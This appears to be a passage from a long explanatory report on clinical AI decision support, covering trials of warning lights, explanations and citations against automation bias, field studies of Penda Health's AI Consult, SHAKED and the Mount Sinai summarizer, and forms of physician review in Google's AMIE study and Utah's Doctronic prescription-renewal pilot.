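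Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen these warnings. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

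In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings may have prevented about half of that kind of loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The 7.6-point gain is an average across three vignettes with flawed recommendations and three with correct ones. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was correct, they added about 15 points when it was wrong. But they could also have made physicians doubt correct advice and score lower on those vignettes, in which case the gain on the flawed ones was larger.

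The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the lights. The income experiment suggests the lights mattered more, though perhaps any colored signal would have reminded physicians to read carefully. To test this, researchers could show a third group lights with randomly chosen colors.

According to the trial's registered plan, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in a recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 would average 85 and produce a red light, while ratings of 100, 100 and 95 would produce an orange light.

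A hospital could produce the same lights for real recommendations, because the method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. But the lights might be much less informative. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three models were checking for mistakes they might never have made themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, may well make it too. The other two might too, since many of the models in Wind's radiology study made dangerous errors on the same questions.

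Language models also tend to overstate their confidence, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites a study that found this on open-ended clinical questions. The study also tested whether signals based on how consistently a model gave the same answer could identify wrong answers. These signals had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.79, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They would be useful but would miss many errors.

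False alarms would also be more common in a clinic than in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong. Suppose red lights appear on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong | 5% are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red lights on wrong recommendations | 400 | 40 |
| Red lights on correct recommendations | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 30% |

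In the second column, a recommendation with a red light is still six times as likely to be wrong as the average one, so it deserves a closer look. But physicians who find that seven in ten red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them, as they do with medication warnings.

### Explanations

Experiments have mostly found that showing physicians the reasons behind a recommendation doesn't reliably help them reject it when the reasons are bad.

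CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, describes a 2023 trial in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used vignettes to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Half the clinicians also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

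Without AI, clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heat maps. Clinicians were also shown predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave every patient aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

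A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not why they did. To catch the biased model, a physician had to notice that the heat map highlighted the bones, realize that bone density indicates age, and infer that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia.

Language models can instead write out their reasons. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of explanation in experiments where 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. The AI showed either its prediction and confidence alone or one of three explanations: similar images, a heat map, or a language model's explanation in plain words (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical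 Diagnosis*).

Among lay people, the language model's explanations produced both the largest gains and the largest losses. Xu told Columbia DBMI, his department, that the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If those are percentage points, explanations would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right in more than about 62% of cases. A developer could then truthfully report an overall improvement even though the explanations had made the AI's wrong answers more harmful.

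The physicians' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which suggests that clinical experience helps people resist it. But steady accuracy doesn't prove that the physicians relied on the AI to the right degree, because a physician who ignored it completely would also be unaffected by its mistakes.

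In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations reduced medical students' accuracy, and the students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A student who had accepted a false explanation would therefore have had little reason to ask for help.

Some explanations help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations similar to a dermatologist's. The improvement was statistically significant but uneven: 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. An earlier study of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations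 also increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, which is desirable only to the extent that the AI and the diagnoses are right.

Studies that leave out wrong advice can produce the results that look strongest. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge. In such a study, any explanation that makes people more likely to follow the advice will improve their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge whether the advice is right.

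Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations and concluded that the methods used in this research are still fragile. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or familiar medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the AI. Heat maps and related methods more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. A hospital that chooses explanations by asking staff which ones they like could therefore choose ones that don't improve decisions.

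### Links to sources

Many clinical AI tools cite their sources so that physicians can check an answer against something the model didn't write. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that physicians resisted wrong advice less often when its citations seemed to support it, and shows that citations are also useful as a signal.

In that study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

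When most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one source supported the model's answer, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. It is therefore reasonable to trust answers more when their sources seem to support them, but physicians may still accept a wrong answer because its sources are convincing.

The evidence for that danger comes from only 48 decisions in which the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. No group saw the same answers without citations, so the improvement in accuracy could have come entirely from the model's answers. A better test would randomly remove the citations from half of the answers and compare how often physicians accepted right and wrong advice with and without them.

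### Training

The trial of colored warnings required physicians to have at least 10 hours of AI training, including practice in writing instructions for a language model and evaluating its answers. Everyone in both of Qazi's trials had taken a course, so neither trial measured the training's effect. Physicians in the second trial still benefited from warnings, so the training evidently left room for improvement.

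*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* compared physicians with and without an exercise meant to adjust their trust in an AI system. The physicians read patient histories and the system's lists of possible diagnoses. The study reports that the exercise made no difference to diagnostic accuracy, and physicians who did it overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%. The researchers suggest that the exercise may have failed because nothing warned physicians when they were trusting the AI too much. The study was quasi-experimental, which makes differences between the groups harder to interpret than in a fully randomized trial.

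Medical schools have started to teach the subject too. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then did an exercise with a chatbot. The paper describes research on automation bias at this stage of training as limited.

A lecture can teach physicians that models make mistakes, but a general warning may only make them more skeptical of every answer. To learn which answers to doubt, they probably need practice on cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong. Wang and coauthors similarly claim that people learn when to trust an AI more from exposure than from explanation. They point out that participants in the income experiment made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI any better. But every group received feedback after each decision,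 so the experiment can't show what effect exposure had. Clinicians also rarely get such quick, clear feedback about their patients.

To measure the effect of a course, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take it immediately or later, then test both groups with correct and wrong advice. If the test counted only the errors physicians caught, a course that taught them to reject everything would score well. Repeating the test some months later would show whether the effect lasts, which matters because physicians may become less careful after a long run of good answers.

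### Ranking the remedies

Warnings about individual recommendations have the best evidence, since they improved physicians' reasoning in a randomized trial that included wrong advice. But this was a single trial with 72 participants and planted errors, and the warnings rank first in large part because the other evidence is weak.

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Warnings about individual recommendations | One randomized trial of physicians | Better diagnostic reasoning |
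| 2. Explanations | Many studies, including large trials of clinicians | Small gains from good advice, unreliable protection from bad advice |
| 3. Links to sources | Physicians before and after seeing cited answers | Better accuracy, but the cause is unclear |
| 4. Confidence or accuracy on similar cases | One experiment with lay people | Better decisions, except when the figure is misleading |
| 5. Training | One quasi-experiment with physicians | No improvement in accuracy |
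| 6. Overall accuracy, labels and model cards | One experiment with lay people, on overall accuracy only | No clear improvement |

Explanations rank second because researchers have studied them far more than the other remedies and some specialists benefited from them. If the ranking depended only on how certain the results are, they would come first, because several studies found that a convincing explanation can make wrong advice more harmful.

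Training ranks low more because good trials are lacking than because evidence shows it fails, so it could move up the list quickly. It can also be combined with all the other remedies. For example, a course could teach physicians what a red light means and how often it is wrong.

A hospital that wants to try warning lights could first test them on a few hundred past recommendations whose accuracy it has checked. If the lights miss most of the model's errors, showing them to physicians could do harm, because a green light on a wrong recommendation may persuade physicians not to check it.

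## What trials in working clinics have found

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has used a tool called AI Consult that shows clinicians a red, yellow or green light during each patient visit. The light grades the clinician's work rather than the model's advice. Red means that a language model has rated something in the clinician's notes or plan as a serious problem.

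Three studies covered the use of AI Consult between July 2024 and July 2025. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Physicians might make fewer of the mistakes that AI Consult checks for, and so gain less from it.

### How AI Consult's alerts reach clinicians

In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Since January 2025, the record system has sent the notes to the model (GPT-4o in all three studies) whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescriptions. A green check means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

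*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much depended on timing. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. After the launch, replies slowed because so many clinics were using the model at once, which earlier tests had missed. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

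### Harmful advice in the first version

Penda's own staff audited 100 random cases from the first version and found no harmful responses. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later had a panel of physicians review 1,469 records for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), including 37 that raised major safety concerns.

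If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the staff had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none in their audit. The two groups probably applied different standards or reviewed different kinds of responses, since the panel reviewed only the tool's most detailed type. If the staff counted only major concerns, their chance of finding none would have been about 8%.

The same panel judged that 99% of responses followed local guidelines. A response can follow the guidelines overall and still include one dangerous suggestion, so a hospital should ask about both guideline adherence and dangerous suggestions.

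Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations. They didn't act on the other 48, but they may have ignored some of these without noticing that they were harmful, so they detected at most 42%. In 118 encounters, the tool's advice helped reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes. That is more than the 67 cases in which clinicians adopted harmful advice, but the margin is much smaller than the 99% figure suggests. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

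### Fewer errors in the notes

In the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the automatic version. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report for the main study period.

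| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Even with the tool, the raters found a treatment error in about half of all visits. Some of these errors may reflect the raters' standards, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). This disagreement doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the raters didn't know which group each visit was in, and their inconsistency would tend to make a real difference look smaller.

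A more serious problem is that the raters saw only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Raters couldn't tell a clinician who asked about fever but didn't write it down from one who never asked. Better record-keeping could therefore explain part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, where the gains were largest. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

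In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with AI Consult, which could easily be chance. Penda then started coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues at resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the other group, where the model checked notes but didn't show clinicians the alerts. The published reductions are therefore the combined effect of the software and the management campaign.

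The share of visits in which the first check of any section triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Clinicians may have learned better medicine, or learned what to write to avoid an alert. To tell which, researchers would need to test the same clinicians with the tool switched off and without relying on their notes.

Raters found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green signal for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red one. For the choice of tests, the error rate did not clearly differ by color. A red alert is therefore worth taking seriously, but a green signal does not confirm that the plan is correct.

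### Patient outcomes in the randomized trial

Penda also phoned patients during the 2025 study, and 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the non-AI group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no recorded answer. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

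Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient belonged to decided which events met this definition.

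Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failures.

Adjustment turned a slightly worse result into a better one, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, and another contributed 90 and 585. Suppose a tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1.3% to 1% at another. If 80% of the AI group but only 20% of the control group came from the first clinic, the overall failure rates would be 2.6% with the tool and 1.8% without it, even though the tool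 helped at both clinics.

The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell only by the same proportion as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, they would drop from about 20 per 1,000 patients to 17 or 18, and a trial of this size would probably not detect the difference. Detecting even a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients by the standard sample-size formula.

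NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline claim mainly on 2,000 records, in which expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the tool, AI Consult. When the researchers checked specific decisions, they found no such improvement. For example, the antibiotic decision was correct for 42% of feverish patients in the AI group and 46% in the control group. These checks involved few patients (145 and 170 in this case), so they could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the evidence that AI Consult improves notes is stronger than the evidence that it improves treatment.

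Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Reviewers considered 92% of 1,000 red-alert responses safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. More encouragement might have improved patients' outcomes, but a trial without it probably shows more accurately what a clinic would get by only installing the software.

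### Why approval was a poor proxy in Nigeria

Reviewers can think more highly of a care plan even when it does no more for the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. The health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after receiving the model's feedback. The plans stated in advance how the diagnosis and prescriptions would depend on laboratory results, according to the trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2026).

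The researchers therefore had an assisted and an unassisted plan for each patient. Physicians at the clinics evaluated and treated the patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests showed which patients had common conditions. Academic physicians later reviewed some of the notes, also without knowing which were model-assisted.

| Who or what judged the result | Finding |
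| --- | --- |
| Health workers | Changed prescriptions for over half of patients and were highly satisfied |
| Academic physicians reading notes | Rated assisted plans higher |
| Physicians treating the patients | Saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment |
| Laboratory tests | No significant increase in detected cases |

The feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary tract infection and anemia. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a urinary tract infection. Without feedback, a health worker tests 20 patients and finds seven infections. With feedback, she tests 35 and still finds seven. Each extra test might have a sensible reason, and the new plans would look more thorough, but they would cost more without finding any more infections.

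Satisfaction was a poor proxy because the health workers didn't know which patients had the condition, which was why they needed the test. People can be grateful for a plausible suggestion even if the result is negative, and they never see what would have happened without it. The academic physicians knew more medicine but still had only the notes to judge from. Raman and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to the health workers, but the academic physicians gave those ratings. This makes the result more worrying because hospitals often rely on this kind of expert review.

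The treating physicians could have been wrong too, but they had met the patients, and the laboratory tests didn't depend on how well anyone wrote. The model may also have lacked local knowledge. In a presentation of the project, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) said they wanted to know whether a model could help "out of the box", whereas Penda had written Kenyan guidelines into its model's instructions.

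### Falling use in an emergency department

Clinicians also have to keep using a tool for it to help. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study that evaluated SHAKED, a decision-support system combining several language models, over four weeks. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the system.

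Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a physician would open the system by 28%. A physician who used it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but the later hours of a shift may also be busier or leave more patients whose diagnosis is already settled. Fatigue during a shift doesn't explain why use fell over the four weeks, since every week had early and late hours. Some physicians may have tried the new tool and decided it wasn't worth the time.

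Low use makes the result on length of stay hard to interpret. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes whenever a physician used it, but physicians used it for 30% of patients, the average saving across all patients would be six minutes, which is hard to detect in a stay of nearly five hours. How long patients wait also depends on beds, scans and laboratory results, which better advice may not speed up.

A physician could reasonably conclude that SHAKED rarely gives bad advice, although a sample of 100 can't rule out a rate of about 5%. She would have no good evidence that it shortens stays. The odds that physicians used SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so it may be more useful for particular questions than for every patient.

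### Ease of use and accuracy at Mount Sinai

Clinicians can find a tool easy to use without trusting what it writes. At Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, researchers evaluated a summarizer built into Epic's record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that 97.8% of surveyed clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. Fewer than half used it frequently or expected it to make them more efficient.

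The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 separate statements. An automatic detector flagged 11.79% of the statements as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. Yesil Science calls the flagged statements fabricated, but physicians checked the detector on only five summaries, containing 295 statements. They agreed with it on 97% of those statements.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because if 12% of statements were false, a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 88% of the time. Even if the five summaries were typical, disagreement on 3% of statements means the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies that used language models to grade medical output, found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied substantially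 between tasks. The Mount Sinai figure is a good reason to check the summaries, but it is only a rough estimate of the error rate.

The summarizer used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. This may be fine, because hospital notes repeat one another and a good summary leaves most of them out. But a clinician can't tell from the summary whether the unused notes included an allergy or an abnormal scan. To find out, researchers would have to list the important facts in the full record and count how many are missing from the summary.

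### Epic's sepsis model and local validation

Epic also made the sepsis model that became the best-known example of why hospitals should validate models locally. It was a conventional prediction model that gave each patient a risk score. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at Michigan Medicine and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

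The researchers applied Epic's sepsis model to 38,455 hospital stays, about 6.6% of which involved sepsis. The AUC, which is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they tested, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases. Per 1,000 stays, it would have flagged about 180 patients, only 22 of whom had sepsis, and missed another 44 patients with sepsis.

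A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected much better performance. It could have found the problem by testing the model on its own records before nurses had to respond to alerts. The test would also have to use the hospital's own definition of sepsis and count only alerts that came early enough to affect care.

Language models need local tests too. At Penda, the first version of AI Consult interpreted "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 meters above sea level. Exam questions written elsewhere would probably not have revealed either mistake.

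### The evidence a hospital can ask for

A hospital can collect evidence in stages, so that it finds the cheapest problems to detect before it exposes patients to risk.

| Stage | What the hospital learns |
| --- | --- |
| Retrospective test on past records | Whether the output is accurate for local patients and notes |
| Silent running on current patients | Whether it is accurate and on time with live, incomplete data |
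| Supervised pilot | Whether clinicians use it, and how they respond to its mistakes |
| Randomized trial | Whether it changes care or patients' health |
| Monitoring after updates | Whether the earlier results still hold |

Before anyone sees the output of the retrospective test, the hospital should decide what counts as a harmful error. Penda's audit and the later panel review show how far two teams can differ on this. The test should also use only information that was available when the clinician had to decide. For example, a sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders as input may be detecting that a physician already suspects an infection.

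In silent running, the software processes current patients' records but shows clinicians nothing. The hospital can compare the output with what happened to the patients. To estimate a sepsis model's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital would need around 100 sepsis cases, or about 1,500 hospital stays at Michigan's sepsis rate. Silent running can reveal missing data, slow responses from the software and an unmanageable number of alerts, but it can't show how clinicians will respond to the output.

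The hospital must also decide whether anyone will look at the silent alerts. In Penda's 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Korom and colleagues think the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. Having a physician review the most urgent alerts would protect patients, although it would weaken the comparison with ordinary care.

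During a supervised pilot, staff should watch clinicians at work as well as collect their ratings. Penda's staff discovered the slow replies by watching them work. They also found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medication, too late for an alert to change the prescription. Someone should also compare a sample of outputs and final decisions with an independent source, as in the trial of AI-drafted discharge summaries.

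Few hospitals could run a randomized trial large enough to measure effects on deaths or rare complications. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. A single hospital could more realistically measure something the tool is meant to change directly, such as the time until patients with sepsis receive antibiotics, and look to larger trials elsewhere for evidence of effects on health. It should choose the measure in advance and avoid one that improves just because notes get longer.

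These results are for one version of the software. Agweyu and colleagues describe theirs as a benchmark for one point in time, and AI Consult's design makes it easy to replace the underlying model. When the model is replaced, a hospital could repeat the retrospective test and run the new version silently alongside the old one, with physicians reviewing the cases where the two disagree.

Some answers would differ even without an update. When clinicians at Mount Sinai had the summarizer regenerate a summary, the two summaries had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time. The hospital should run the old version twice on the same records before comparing it with the new one. If the old version's two answers differ in 20% of cases and the new version differs from the old in 22%, the update has probably changed little. If the new version differs in 50%, physicians need to check whether those changes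 make the advice better or worse.

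## Forms of clinician review, legal duties and liability

After testing a model, a hospital still has to decide which outputs clinicians will check, when they will do it, and what they can do about a bad output. A rule that calls for "human oversight" can leave all of these decisions open, even though they limit how many errors clinicians can catch and affect who is held responsible for the rest.

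### Four forms of review

| Form | Who checks | What and when | Power to stop an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-off | Usually the treating clinician | Every output, before it takes effect | Can change or reject it |
| Delayed review | A supervising physician | The history and plan, after the AI's interview but before the patient gets advice | Can change the plan or contact the patient |
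| Audit | A physician who may never meet the patients | A sample of finished cases, days or weeks later | Can correct the system, but often too late for the patient |
| Escalation | A physician on call | Only the cases the system passes on | Decides those cases and never sees the others |

Sign-off is the usual arrangement for AI scribes and drafted messages. It gives a clinician the chance to catch every error, although she may miss most. An audit mainly protects future patients, by showing how often the system goes wrong. An auditor who reads 10% of decisions has a one in ten chance of seeing any particular dangerous one.

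Escalation depends on the system identifying difficult cases. Suppose it would make serious errors in 20 of 1,000 cases and escalates 12 of those 20 to a physician. Even a perfect physician would prevent only 12 of the errors, because no one would review the other eight cases.

### Google's study of delayed review

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested delayed review with AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. AMIE interviewed patients by text but was instructed not to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second program screened each reply for such advice before the patient saw it. After the interview, AMIE wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

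A primary care physician then opened the case on a screen that showed the transcript, the note and the draft. She could edit the note and the draft, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Because she didn't have to be present during the interview, she could review the case whenever she had time.

The study used 60 scenarios performed by actors. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The 20 reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and didn't know who had conducted each interview.

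They approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. Independent physicians rated the overall quality of AMIE's reviewed cases higher than that of either comparison group's. But the reviewers' edits contributed little to the diagnoses:

| Effect of edits on the quality of AMIE's diagnoses | Scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Better | 4 |
| No change | 43 |
| Worse | 13 |

Edits improved diagnoses more often when people had conducted the interview (in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the other group). Part of the difference may be that AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so edits were less likely to improve them and more likely to make them worse. The reviewers also removed invented details, added warnings and sent patients to more urgent care, and a diagnosis score doesn't measure these changes. Vedadi and colleagues report that, in the cases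 they examined closely, reviewers consistently corrected the invented details. Still, in 43.3% of AMIE's cases, the independent physicians thought the message to the patient had not been edited appropriately.

Delayed review also limits what the physician knows, because a reviewer can't read the answer to a question that AMIE didn't ask. AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs on each scenario's checklist. This was more than either group of clinicians, and even a good clinician wouldn't be expected to ask about all of them. In interviews, reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

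Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review would take 12, so 1,000 patients would require 12,000 minutes of physician time instead of 20,000. The reviewers didn't approve the message in 6.7% of cases. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the total would rise to about 13,300 minutes, and physicians would still spend a third less time, or about 110 fewer hours.

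The time saving is uncertain because the two times come from different studies, and actors typing are easier to interview than many patients. The reviewers had no training in the task and found it tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long. Google's parent company paid for the study. The study shows that physicians can work this way, but gives little reason to think their review made AMIE's diagnoses more accurate.

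### Reduced review in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions. State and federal law don't normally let software do this, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. It excludes controlled substances, and the system can't start a new drug or change a dose.

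The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system reads the photograph and compares it with prescription records from Surescripts, a national network. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. The patient and the pharmacist can each ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI.

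Physician review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, afterward |

A reviewer reads as many cases in phase two as in phase one, but she can no longer stop a bad prescription before the pharmacy receives it. She could still phone the patient, which may be enough if a mistake would take weeks to do harm, but may not be if the drug interacts dangerously with one the patient started yesterday.

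Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent care visits, in which its system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study is weak evidence for this use because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, and because agreement with a clinician doesn't show that either plan was right.

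### The first results

Utah published results from the first five months in May. TechTarget reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that would mean:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
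| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The 65 disputed renewals matter most for safety, because in phase three nearly all such renewals would go through without a physician seeing them. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reports that Doctronic rated the disagreements from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

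According to a State of Utah presentation, reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the highest agreement any system could reach. But the physicians were reviewing the system's recommendation, and people who see a recommendation first tend to move toward it. A better test would have a physician decide from the same information without knowing the system's recommendation.

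According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot's sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Utah has since started an independent review, which should help address the reviewers' lack of independence.

### How many minutes each form takes

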